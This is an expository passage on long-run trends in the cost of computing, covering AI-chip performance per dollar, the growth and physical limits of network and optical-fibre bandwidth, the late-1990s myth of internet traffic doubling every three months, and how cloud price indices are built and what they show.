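The 3% average annual fall for recent processors is low largely because of one result. The cost of floating-point work done one task at a time rose by about 15% a year after 2015, which Coyle and Hampton attribute partly to demand from AI and other heavy computing and partly to shortages from 2020. Without this result, the average fall would be nearly 9% a year. The sample is also weighted towards expensive servers, so it provides little evidence about laptops or phones.

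Graphics chips kept getting cheaper faster than processors, so the overall fall in cost depends on how much of the world's computing had moved to them. Nobody had data on that share, so the study used three assumptions. If graphics chips did 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grew by 10% a year, the cost of computation fell by about 4% a year between 2015 and 2022. If their share instead grew by 30% a year, the cost fell by about 17% a year. Using the share of graphics chips in the world's top 500 supercomputers gives about 13%. The estimates depend so heavily on the assumed share that none deserves much confidence as a single measure of progress.

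The date of the slowdown is also uncertain. The working paper puts it in the mid-2010s "but not earlier", while the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), puts it at 2010. The estimates above also show progress in processors slowing after 2005. The authors chose 2005 and 2015 as the years in which the rate could change, so the regression can show that progress slowed but not exactly when.

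The total gain since 2000 is still large. Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, estimates it at about 100-fold if the use of graphics chips grew slowly and nearly 300-fold if it grew quickly. She adds that cloud computing, adjusted for the speed of the machines, cost less than a tenth of what it had a decade earlier.

### What a dollar buys in AI chips

A researcher who knows how many of each chip people bought doesn't need to guess the weights. Epoch AI has sales estimates for AI chips, and its 2026 measure divides the total performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by everything buyers spent on them:

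performance per dollar = Σ (performanceᵢ × unitsᵢ) ÷ Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Here i stands for each type of chip, and Σ means adding up all of them. Performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, so a 16-bit operation counts twice as much as an 8-bit one. Without this adjustment, a chip could seem to double in speed just by switching to less precise arithmetic. Prices are in 2025 dollars.

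The measure covers 24 chips: seven each from Nvidia and AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei, and one each from Amazon and the Chinese firm Cambricon. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 illustrate the weighting. Performance per dollar is measured relative to Nvidia's H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending ($ billion) | Performance per dollar × spending |
|---|---|---|---|
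| Nvidia H100/H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| All others | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

The average dollar bought 2.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100 (139.8 divided by 60.12). A simple average of the six rows is 2.96 because it counts Google's chip as heavily as Nvidia's GB300, on which buyers spent about twenty times as much.

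Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, when a steady growth rate is fitted to the twelve quarters. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and the cost of a unit of performance falls by about 33% a year. Nordhaus's series improved at about the same pace in the 1950s and much faster in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

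Growth was uneven. The same calculation gives 0.92 for the first quarter of 2023, 0.98 for the second quarter of 2024 and 1.96 a year later. In late 2023, about 86% of spending went to the H100 and its close relative the H200, so buyers were mostly getting the same product at nearly the same price. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell (the GB200 and GB300), accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. As it took over, performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. Growth then slowed to about 2% in the final quarter.

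The 49% therefore reflects one product changeover and the lull before it. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. The confidence interval reflects the scatter of twelve points around a line and doesn't account for the risk that the next generation will be late or disappointing. A longer comparison gives the 49% some support. In 2025 Nvidia's GB300 offered about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which also implies a doubling about every 1.7 years. But both are hand-picked flagships, and a typical buyer may have done worse.

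Most of the growth comes from buyers moving to newer chips. The measure uses a single price for every chip except the H100, so it misses later discounts on the others. US export controls also affect it. To comply with them, Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20, which had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20 in the first quarter of 2025, which lowered that quarter's average performance per dollar by about 9%.

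### What the AI-chip measure leaves out

The cost of a calculation depends on the chip's performance per dollar and on how long and how hard the chip works. At the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. Over four years of running day and night at peak speed, that comes to about 10 billion billion 16-bit operations per dollar, or a third as many at a third of peak speed. Electricity, cooling and the rest of the server add to the cost, but Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip and the card or module that holds it.

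Peak speed comes from the maker's specification sheet, and real programs seldom reach it. Memory is often the reason. A chip has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can multiply them, so the speed it achieves is at most the smaller of two quantities:

peak speed, or memory bandwidth × operations per byte fetched

Suppose a chip can do 2,000 trillion operations per second and fetch 3 trillion bytes per second. A program that does 100 operations with each byte can't run faster than 300 trillion operations per second, or 15% of the peak. Doubling the chip's peak speed would not make this program faster.

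This gap has been widening. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per dollar rose by 40.8% a year across Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025, near Epoch AI's figure of 45% before inflation. Memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only 7.8% a year. Over ten years, those rates multiply speed per dollar by about 31 and bandwidth per dollar by about two. They used launch prices and did not weight the chips by sales, but neither choice could plausibly explain so large a difference. Work that is heavy on arithmetic, such as much of AI training, benefits more than work that mainly moves data.

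Connections between chips also matter, because a large AI model runs on many chips that have to exchange results. A chip with a modest peak speed and fast links can outperform one with a higher peak speed and slow links. Measures of arithmetic speed can understate growth in useful capacity as well as overstate it. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured by 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold.

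The choice of number format can also change the result. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 14,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Multiplying each rate by its number of bits gives the same chip a score about 55% higher in the 4-bit format.

Using sale prices for Nvidia's chips but procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's greatly affects comparisons between chips. At procurement cost, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of a GB300, but an outside customer would probably find the gap much smaller. The effect on the average is slight, because the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together accounted for only 5% of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Doubling their prices would lower that quarter's figure from 2.32 to about 2.22.

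The distortion will grow if more buyers turn to chips that companies designed for their own use. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling Google's chips to outside customers, but Epoch AI's series does not yet include those sales. Once it does, some of Google's chips will have a market price, and the average could fall even if no chip becomes a worse buy. The series also leaves out several specialized chips, including those from Cerebras and Groq and those that Microsoft and Meta design for their own use.

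## Network capacity and the price of bandwidth

The bandwidth of a link between computers is the number of bits (binary digits) it can carry each second. Engineers and writers have proposed several counterparts to Moore's law for bandwidth, some based on decades of measurements and others on almost no evidence. In the late 1990s, before the crash of 2000, telecoms companies and their investors spent heavily, relying on a growth rate that hardly anyone had checked.

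### Four laws and their evidence

Edholm's law describes the data rates of three kinds of everyday connection: wireless (mobile phones), "nomadic" (Wi-Fi, which people can use in different places but not fully on the move) and wired (office networks). On a logarithmic chart, all three follow nearly parallel straight lines. John Yoakum of Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, presented the law at a conference in 2004 and credited his colleague Phil Edholm. The table gives the figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth*, where kb/s, Mb/s and Gb/s are thousands, millions and billions of bits per second.

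| Connection | About 1999 | 2004 | Forecast for about 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless | 5–10 kb/s | 100 kb/s | 1 Mb/s |
| Nomadic | 30–56 kb/s | 1–2 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s |
| Wired | 10 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s |

A tenfold rise in five years, as in the wired row, is growth of 58% a year. The evidence for the law is thin. The nomadic rate rose at least 18-fold between 1999 and 2004 because the first figure is for dial-up modems and the second for home broadband, so the lines are less parallel than the law implies. The industry blog IP Carrier (2014) judged the forecast about right for mobile phones, too low for Wi-Fi and too high for office desktops.

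Hossein Eslambolchi of AT&T Labs made the bolder claim that data rates double every 18 months, but his own example shows slower growth. Home access went from a 1,200-bit-per-second modem in 1980 to broadband of over 1 Mb/s in 2001, a thousandfold rise in 21 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years. Doubling every 18 months would have given a 16,000-fold rise.

Nielsen's law has a longer record. In 1998 Jakob Nielsen, a consultant on website design, proposed that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. According to CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019), he started from a 300-bit-per-second modem in 1984 and measured growth of 53% a year up to 1998 and 49% a year over the next ten years. The measurements were mostly of his own connections, which he kept upgrading.

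Other data suggest that Nielsen's rate of 50% a year is roughly right for the fastest connections on sale but much too high for household demand. Knittle (2016) of CableLabs, the cable industry's research laboratory, found in *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law* that the top speeds providers offered had grown by closer to 60% a year. A European study, described in Advanced Television's *Broadband improvements show 'Neilsen's Law'*, found that demand per broadband home had grown by almost 20% a year over five years. Growth of 50% a year produces a 58-fold increase over a decade, compared with a sixfold increase at 20%.

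Keck's law describes growth in the capacity of a single optical fibre, a thin strand of glass that carries data as light. The journalist Jeff Hecht named it after Donald Keck of the glassmaker Corning, who helped make glass clear enough for the job in the early 1970s. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, puts the growth since the 1970s at 10 million-fold, while the Bell Labs paper *Capacity Trends and Limits of Optical Communication Networks* (2012) gives 10,000-fold over three decades. The larger figure probably includes laboratory records, because it is hard to believe for links in everyday service. A typical fibre system of the mid-2010s carried 8 trillion bits per second (8 Tb/s), and a ten-millionth of that is 0.8 Mb/s, slower than even the first commercial fibre links.

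Gilder's law is closer to a slogan than to a measured trend. In his book *Telecosm* (2000), the technology writer George Gilder wrote that bandwidth grows at least three times as fast as computing power and doubles every six months. The version in KurzweilAI's *The Twenty Laws of the Telecosm* (2001) has no data series behind it. In an earlier essay, Gilder had expected bandwidth to grow anywhere from five to 100 times as fast as microprocessor speeds. Such claims were common. Times Higher Education's *Net outruns Moore's law* (1998) reported that a Cisco executive had told a conference at Stanford that year that coming technologies would advance at five times the pace of Moore's law. Doubling every six months gives a million-fold rise in ten years, but by the Bell Labs figures the capacity of a fibre rose about tenfold in the decade to 2012.

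### How a fibre came to carry trillions of bits

The first fibre systems switched a laser on and off, with each flash or gap standing for one bit. Even very clear glass absorbs and scatters light, leaving only about 2.5% after 80 kilometres, so equipment had to detect and resend the signal every few tens of kilometres. For years, and long after other methods became available, engineers raised capacity mainly by making lasers and detectors faster and by designing fibres that stopped the flashes from spreading into one another. The standard speed for long-distance links rose to 10 Gb/s in 2002 and 40 Gb/s in 2010, according to POTs and PANs' *The Rapid Evolution of Transport Lasers* (2026).

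In the 1990s operators began sending light of many slightly different colours down the same fibre, each carrying its own stream of data, and separating them at the far end much as a prism would. Engineers call this wavelength-division multiplexing. It became cheap thanks to an amplifier made from a short length of fibre containing a trace of erbium. A nearby laser supplies the energy, and the fibre boosts all the colours at once without converting the light to electricity and back, so one chain of amplifiers could serve 80 channels.

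The third advance, coherent detection, reached the market in about 2010. The transmitter varies both the strength of the light and its phase, which is the timing of its waves, instead of switching the light on and off. Each pulse, or symbol, can then take many distinguishable forms, and a symbol with M possible forms carries log₂ M bits. On/off signalling has two forms and carries one bit per symbol, while 16 forms carry four bits. The receiver needs a lot of computing to tell the forms apart after thousands of kilometres, so 100 Gb/s channels had to wait for faster chips (World Economic Forum 2016). A typical system has 80 such channels, which together carry 8 Tb/s, and packing the colours more closely raises this to about 12 Tb/s.

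Keck's law therefore results from several methods, each of which took over as an earlier one slowed. The last of them relied on Moore's law.

### Why the growth is flattening

In 1948 Claude Shannon of Bell Labs worked out the most data that any channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Capacity grows only logarithmically with signal power. When the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, each hertz can carry four bits per second. Doubling that to eight requires a signal 255 times as strong as the noise, which takes 17 times as much power.

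In a fibre even that route closes, because strong light changes the optical properties of the glass. Each colour then distorts itself and the others, and the receiver can't undo all the damage. A common approximation treats the distortion as extra noise that grows with the cube of the power P:

S/N = P ÷ (A + kP³)

A is the noise from the amplifiers and k measures how strongly the glass distorts the signal. As P rises, the ratio improves until the distortion is half as large as the amplifier noise, then gets worse. The capacity at this peak is the nonlinear Shannon limit. René-Jean Essiambre and colleagues at Bell Labs calculated it for particular networks and concluded that modern coherent systems were already close to it. Nokia's *Meeting the demand for optical bandwidth over the next decade* reaches the same conclusion about the latest equipment.

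At the peak, S/N varies with the cube root of 1/k, so a fibre that reacts 1,000 times less strongly to light improves the ratio only tenfold. Capacity grows by a smaller factor still, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio. Researchers have made such fibres with a hollow core that carries the light. David Richardson of the University of Southampton estimated that they might triple capacity.

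The Bell Labs figures imply that growth in a fibre's capacity slowed from about 41% a year in the first two decades to 26% a year in the third. Nokia gives an average of 40% a year for a more recent period of two decades in which capacity rose "more than one-hundred-fold", but a hundredfold rise in 20 years is only 26% a year, and growth of 40% a year would produce a rise of more than 800-fold.

According to Nokia's *A history of beating optical limits is our best hope*, the frequency band that most amplifiers use is nearly exhausted, so the remaining ways to add capacity are to open new bands, get a little more from each band, or use more fibres or cores. New bands can multiply capacity, but each can be opened only once. In Gazettabyte's *How scaling optical networks is soon to change*, Brian Smith of the optical components maker Lumentum says the chips that process coherent signals are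 also improving more slowly. In August 2026, Electronics360's *Challenges in fiber optic communication* reported that engineers were starting to ask whether a single fibre was near its physical limit.

### Why more fibres don't make bits much cheaper

An operator can always use a second fibre. Suppose that a route costs F for trenches, cables and buildings, that the equipment for each fibre costs K, and that each fibre carries C. With n fibres in use,

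cost per unit of capacity = F ÷ (n × C) + K ÷ C

While C was rising, both terms fell. Once C stops rising, adding fibres still shrinks the first term, but the second stays the same unless equipment gets cheaper, because each fibre needs its own chain of amplifiers and set of lasers. Erbium amplifiers lowered costs so much because one chain could boost every colour of light in a fibre.

Andrew Ellis of Aston University said that each new generation of equipment had delivered four times the performance for twice the energy, halving the energy per bit. If operators duplicate equipment instead, four times the capacity takes four times the energy.

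This matters less in the short run because the boom of around 2000 left plenty of unused fibre in the ground. A director at Infinera, which makes optical equipment, told Communications of the ACM that lighting a spare fibre requires an amplifier about every 80 kilometres, and that the amplifiers are not very expensive. Richardson and others hope to put several cores inside one fibre and amplify them all together, which would lower K. The Infinera director doubted that this would happen soon, because it requires new cables, connectors and splicing tools.

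The same shift to parallel links has occurred inside data centres. According to serverascode's *Moore's Law and the Datacenter* (2016), a 100 Gb/s connection consisted of four 25 Gb/s connections working together, much as processor makers turned to multiple cores when clock speeds stopped rising. One reason is that networks need much more capacity than a single laser can supply. Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling Optical Fiber Networks* (2015) reports that the data rate per colour of laser light has historically grown around 20% a year, while the capacity of routers, which direct traffic between links, has grown 40% to 60% a year. Over ten years, those rates would multiply the capacity of a laser by about six and that of a router by 29 to 110.

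### The myth of traffic doubling every three months

A link's capacity is the most data it can carry, and its traffic is the data people send over it. In the late 1990s almost everyone in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. *Internet growth*, a paper by Andrew Odlyzko, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, gives examples of this belief. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved the supply of fibre could not possibly keep up.

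Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had already checked the claim. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put growth at about 100% a year. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) gave a longer series for the main long-distance links, or backbones, in the United States.

| December of | Traffic (terabytes per month) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
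| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

The figures up to 1994 are precise because the National Science Foundation ran the main backbone and measured its traffic. The later figures are estimates because most commercial carriers kept their numbers private. Traffic doubled every year from 1990 to 1994. Over the next two years it grew 92-fold, doubling every 3.7 months, so the popular claim had once been true. From 1996 to 2000 it grew by between 91% and 120% a year.

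Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. If traffic had doubled every three months for six years from late 1994, it would have grown 17 million-fold. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that each of 150 million American users would then have been receiving about 5 Mb/s around the clock. Most people had modems that ran at 28 kb/s at best and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

Traffic on two academic networks grew more slowly than capacity, contrary to the related belief that users would immediately fill any new capacity. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that afternoon traffic was already close to the new limit, but its own statistics showed that daily traffic had risen by less than a third. On the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, traffic from the United States grew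 by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. At those rates traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the link ended up about a fifth as full as it had been. Odlyzko thought this was normal because people buy fast links to get quick responses, just as they buy fast computers that sit idle nearly all the time.

Telecoms shares crashed in 2000 when investors realized that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. Coffman and Odlyzko found no sudden slowdown in traffic, the explanation some analysts gave. At Telstra, Australia's main carrier, internet traffic had almost exactly doubled every year from late 1997 to late 2000. The industry had built for a faster rate of growth that had ended years earlier.

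The two researchers then proposed their own law, that internet traffic naturally doubles every year, and argued that it could hold for the rest of the decade. They said growth might return to about 30% a year, the older rate for data networks, but did not expect it to. Growth later slowed to about that rate. *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (Odlyzko, 2017) described traffic growth as "continuing its long decline", and Bennett (2022), in a talk on fibre capacity, put it at 30% a year from 2017 to 2022.

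Growth has slowed further among consumers in rich countries. Analysys Mason's *A crisis of overproduction in bandwidth*, which covers the United States, South Korea, Japan and Europe up to 2023, describes growth as lower than ever before. The consultancy rules out a shortage of capacity as the cause, since the networks that reach homes and phones have "never been emptier". IEEE Spectrum's *It's Time To Rethink 6G* predicts that the data rates people need will level off below 1 Gb/s unless habits change dramatically. Nielsen's growth rate of 50% a year, extended from his 1984 modem, would give a high-end user about 7.5 Gb/s in 2026. However, Bennett showed that some long-distance fibre routes were filling up, so spare capacity in one part of a network does not guarantee it in another.

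### What customers pay for a bit

Prices have not closely followed capacity or traffic. By Coffman and Odlyzko's figures, American mobile phone companies took in about $49 billion in 2000 and carried about 1,500 terabytes of calls a month. Internet providers took in less than $25 billion, while the backbones carried at least 20,000 terabytes a month. Mobile customers therefore paid about $2.70 per megabyte and internet customers at most about 10 cents. The gap reflects how much people valued mobile calls more than the cost of carrying them.

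Savings on equipment also don't always reach the customer. From 1969 to 1999 the performance per dollar of packet switches, the machines that direct data through a network, doubled about every 21 months. Platformonomics' *The Gilder Fallacy* (2005) argues that customers of public networks saw much slower improvement because of telephone companies' pricing, local taxes and the cost of the final connection to each home. Companies that built their own networks could get much closer to the 21-month rate. The essay quotes Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, who found that telecoms prices had fallen much more slowly over 40 years than those of any other information technology. Gray concluded that it is usually cheaper to move the computing to the data than the reverse.

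Long contracts can keep a buyer's price high for years after the market price has dropped. Around 2001, carriers still sold undersea cable capacity on 25-year contracts, even though prices on transatlantic routes were falling rapidly. Odlyzko pointed out that a customer whose traffic doubled every year would need almost ten times the capacity within three years, and so should write off the cost over about three years instead of 25.

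### Whether networks can have a Moore's law

In 2013 Martin Geddes, a telecoms consultant, argued that they can't. His case was mainly about delay. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a thousandth of a second, so a signal from San Francisco to New York and back, a round trip of over 8,000 kilometres, takes at least 41 milliseconds however much capacity the link has. The time to fetch a file is roughly

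round-trip delay + file size ÷ bandwidth

For a one-megabyte web page on that route, this comes to about 840 milliseconds at 10 Mb/s, 120 at 100 Mb/s and 49 at 1 Gb/s. A 10 Gb/s link saves only another seven milliseconds. Geddes also stressed that users compete for the same links and that some programs send more data whenever there is spare capacity, which makes delays hard to control by adding more.

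Levent-Levi (2013), in *5 Reasons Why Gordon Moore is Right and Martin Geddes is Wrong*, replied that chips face physical limits as well, and that engineers got around them, for example by adding cores when clock speeds stalled. He thought there was still plenty of room to cut delays. A commenter on the article, apparently Geddes, answered that a thousandfold rise in computing speed is a realistic goal but a thousandfold cut in delay is not.

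Geddes makes the stronger argument about delay, but it doesn't apply to the growth in how much data a link can carry. Engineers have also found ways to hide delay without removing it. A later article in Communications of the ACM points to the old practice of keeping copies of popular files close to users. This works for films and software, but not for a conversation between people on different continents.

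IP Carrier's *Moore's Law, Cooper's Law, Zoning Law* (2011) objects that there is no Moore's law for steel towers, electricity or building work. It cites an estimate that, without new radio spectrum, each national mobile company in the United States might have to spend as much as $40 billion on more, smaller cells to add capacity.

For fibre, the reply is that a company digs a trench once and can then replace the lasers at each end several times. In the cost formula above, F never falls, but each rise in C spreads it over more data. This argument was strong while a fibre's capacity was doubling every two or three years, but it gets weaker as fibres approach the nonlinear Shannon limit. It was always weaker for mobile networks, where adding capacity without new spectrum often means building another tower.

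Even where network equipment improves, customers wait a long time for the benefit. *Networking Research* (2018) reports that new network technology takes decades to deploy and that textbooks from the 1990s still describe commercial networks well.

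## Cloud computing prices

Cloud customers rent remote computers, usually by the hour. Each customer gets a virtual machine, which runs on part of a physical server in the provider's data centre and has a fixed number of processor cores and a fixed amount of memory. Amazon, the largest provider, opened its cloud business in 2006 and has posted its prices on the web since 2009, so economists have a long record of what ordinary buyers pay.

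### Two claims from 2014

In March 2014 Google said that cloud prices should follow Moore's law but so far hadn't. According to Google (2014), hardware costs had improved by 20–30% a year over the previous five years, while cloud prices had fallen by only 8% a year. Google cut its own prices by 30% to 85%, including 32% for virtual machines, about 68% for most customers' storage, and 85% for queries in its data-analysis service. Amazon announced cuts the next day and Microsoft within a week. That October Hölzle (2014), who ran Google's technical infrastructure, announced another reduction "as predicted by Moore's Law".

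Google used "Moore's law" loosely to mean the falling cost of hardware, and its own figures suggest that its cuts left much of the gap between cloud and hardware prices. Assuming the two were in line five years earlier, cloud computing by 2014 cost between 2.0 and 3.9 times what it would have if its price had fallen as fast as hardware prices. A 32% cut would have reduced that to between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

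A few weeks later Greg O'Connor, the head of a software company called AppZero, claimed in *Moore's law gives way to Bezos's law* (2014) that the price of a unit of cloud computing power halves about every three years, a fall of about 20% a year. He named the law after Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. *Cloud Pricing and the Validity of 'Bezos' Law'* (Cole, 2014) gives the prices behind the claim. A unit of computing on Amazon cost 80 cents in 2008, 41 cents in 2011 and 21 cents in 2014. These prices fit the law almost exactly, but there are only three of them, and the last dates from just after the spring price cuts.

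Google put the recent fall in cloud prices at 8% a year, and O'Connor put it at 20%. O'Connor explained the difference in a comment on *bezos law* (2014), a sceptical post on David Rosenthal's blog. He wrote that Google's figure was for the price of a given Amazon machine and ignored a 65% increase in its computing power. A price fall of 8% a year for five years, combined with a 65% gain in power, lowers the price of computing by about 17% a year. This is close to Bezos' law, so most of the disagreement was about how to count improvements in a machine sold at the same price.

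### Two ways to build a price index

A matched-model index tracks the prices of identical products from one period to the next and leaves out products sold in only one of the two. A hedonic index, the kind the US government uses for personal computers, estimates how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as speed or memory, and treats the remaining price change as the true one.

Suppose a provider rents out two types of server, a small one with a speed of 100 for 10 cents an hour and a large one with a speed of 200 for 20 cents, and never changes either price. In the first year it adds a third type with a speed of 140 for 10 cents an hour. In the second year it withdraws the two old types.

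The matched-model index stays constant because it compares prices only for servers on sale throughout each year. Those are the old servers in the first year and the new type in the second, and none of them changed in price.

The simplest hedonic index fits this equation to the servers on sale in two neighbouring periods:

ln(price) = α + β × ln(speed) + δ × D

D is 0 for prices from the earlier period and 1 for prices from the later one, α is a constant, and β measures how steeply price rises with speed. The quality-adjusted price change is e^δ − 1. In the example β is about 1, because a server twice as fast costs twice as much. By that standard the new type should cost 14 cents, so at 10 cents it is 29% cheaper. But it is only one of three types on sale, and the regression weights them equally, so the index falls by just 11% in the first year. It falls by another 20% in the second year,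 when the old types disappear, although no price has changed.

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-model index | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hedonic index | −11% | −20% | −29% |
| Cost of work for a buyer who switches at once | −29% | 0% | −29% |
| Cost of work for a buyer who switches when forced to | 0% | −29% | −29% |

The hedonic index gets the total right, but its timing may not match any particular buyer's experience. The index also depends on β. If the provider charged mainly for memory and very little for speed, β would be small, and a faster processor would barely lower the index, even though a buyer who needs speed would still save 29%.

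In a third approach, used for the official US producer price index, statisticians assume that the price change between an old cloud service and its replacement equals the average change for similar services. In the example that average is zero, so this method misses the improvement entirely, as the matched-model index does.

### Amazon's prices from 2009 to 2016

*The Rise of Cloud Computing* (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, 2021) is the most careful test of the 2014 claims. It uses Amazon's posted prices for every quarter, collected from web pages saved by the Internet Archive. The data cover three products: virtual machines, databases (a virtual machine with database software) and disk storage. The virtual machines came in 55 configurations, in three US regions, with a choice of two operating systems.

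For virtual machines and databases, they ran a hedonic regression on each pair of neighbouring quarters and chained the results. For storage, they used matched models, since a terabyte in 2016 was much the same product as a terabyte in 2009.

| Amazon product | Method | Average yearly fall to the end of 2013 | Average yearly fall, 2014–2016 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines (from 2009) | Hedonic | 5.1% | 10.5% | 6.9% |
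| Databases (from mid-2010) | Hedonic | 3.3% | 22.6% | 11.6% |
| Storage (from 2009) | Matched-model | 12.1% | 25.1% | 17.3% |

Over the whole period, storage prices fell at close to the rate Bezos' law predicted, but prices for virtual machines, the product the law was about, fell much more slowly. The study's index of virtual machine prices dropped from 100 in early 2009 to 48.7 in late 2016, a compound decline of 8.9% a year, which is slightly faster than the average in the table. At that rate, prices took about seven and a half years to halve instead of three.

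The decline was also uneven. The price of virtual machines did not change in 20 of the 31 quarters, and nearly half of the total decline came in the first quarter of 2014, when the index dropped by 28%. Amazon's posted prices don't show that drop, because Amazon withdrew most of its server types and introduced much better ones at roughly the old prices, as in the invented example. A matched-model index would have missed the drop.

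Byrne and colleagues suspect that competition prompted the change, because Microsoft began posting its cloud prices in early 2014 and Google did so later that year. The sudden drop in database and storage prices that spring fits this explanation. But one episode isn't enough to separate the effect of new rivals from that of new processors, which would have arrived anyway.

The index by Byrne and colleagues probably understates the gains for buyers who mainly need speed. In the typical regression, the β for processor power was only 0.21, against 0.63 for memory. At that value, a server that is 40% faster should cost only 7% more, so if it appeared at the old price, the index would count it as about 7% cheaper. Dividing price by speed, roughly as Diane Coyle and David Nguyen did in 2018 for Amazon's prices in the United Kingdom, counts speed in full but ignores memory. Byrne and colleagues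 also had no sales figures, so a server type that hardly anyone rented counted as much as the most popular one.

Cloud prices did not keep falling as fast as they had in 2014. Hedonic regressions on Amazon's prices from mid-2017 to mid-2019 show no change in six of the eight quarters, a fall of about 3% in one and a rise of about 7% in another, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. The 3% fall came just after Amazon introduced a new generation of servers that it described as 14% faster at the same price. The older types stayed on sale, which is probably why so little of the gain appeared in the index.

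Google's prices also stopped falling after the 2014 cuts. Its charges for storage and for sending data out of its cloud had not changed in three years, according to a customer's analysis described in App Developer Magazine.

### Ten years of cloud hardware, part by part

A server is a bundle of parts that improve at different rates, and a single price index does not show this. *Cloudspecs* (2026), by Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis of the Technical University of Munich, measured what a dollar bought on Amazon between 2015 and 2025 for each part separately. It covered 742 server types, excluding those with AI chips, and divided each type's speed or size by its hourly price. By 2025 Amazon had not lowered the standard price of any ordinary server type since 2018, so the price of an existing type did not reflect progress, and all the gains came from new types.

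| What a dollar buys | Gain on Amazon, 2015–2025 | Gain for hardware bought outright |
|---|---|---|
| Processor speed, standard test | About 3-fold | 1.7-fold (AMD server chips, 2017–2025) |
| Processor speed, database tests | 2- to 2.5-fold | Not measured |
| Memory capacity | Very little after 2016 | About 3-fold over ten years |
| Memory bandwidth | 2-fold | About 3-fold over ten years |
| Network bandwidth | 10-fold on specialized types, almost none on others | No reliable prices |
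| Local storage capacity | 2-fold in 2019, very little since | About 3-fold |
| Local storage speed | None since 2016 | More than 5-fold |

Over ten years, Bezos' law predicts a 10-fold gain, while doubling every two years would give a 32-fold gain. Only network bandwidth kept up with Bezos' law, and nothing came near 32-fold. In 2014, Rosenthal doubted that Bezos' law would last even a decade, because industry experts already expected the costs of chips and disks to fall more slowly, and he was right about processors.

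Much of the gain in processors came from Graviton, a line of chips that Amazon designs. Steinert and colleagues estimate that without Graviton the improvement was closer to 2-fold, or about 7% a year. To check whether Amazon was keeping the benefit of better chips for itself, they estimated the progress of AMD's server chips from list prices and published specifications. They found a 1.7-fold gain over eight years, also about 7% a year, which is good evidence that the slowdown in conventional processors came from the technology and not from cloud providers' margins.

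The same comparison gives the opposite result for local storage, the fast solid-state drives inside a server. The type that Amazon introduced in 2016 still offered almost twice as much reading speed per dollar as any later one, even though the drives that companies could buy for their own servers doubled in speed twice after 2020.

Networking improved most. The fastest connection on a processor-focused server rose from 10 to 600 billion bits per second. The gain in bandwidth per dollar came from the server types that Amazon builds for heavy network use, starting in 2018 with hardware of its own design. Bandwidth per dollar hardly changed on other types. Sending data out of Amazon's cloud is expensive despite the cheap bandwidth inside the data centre. It costs about 50 times as much per byte as at the German provider Hetzner, even before counting Hetzner's free allowance.

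The study concludes that memory on Amazon followed the wider market, in which prices fell about 3-fold in ten years. But nearly all of Amazon's gain in memory capacity came in 2016, when it introduced a group of instance types with extra memory. Customers already using those types have seen very little improvement since.

A customer's gain therefore depends on what limits their program's speed, as in Amdahl's law. For example, a program might have spent 60% of its time computing and 40% reading from local storage in 2016. If a dollar now buys three times the computing but no faster storage, the program takes 0.6 ÷ 3 + 0.4 = 0.6 of the old time, so it runs only 1.7 times as fast.

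The database company Snowflake, which runs on rented servers, has found the same unevenness in practice. *Shaved Ice* (2025) reports that Snowflake customers' typical query took 25% less time when it moved from the second generation of Amazon's Graviton chips to the third, and 30% less when it moved to the fourth. A query limited by the network may gain nothing from a faster processor.

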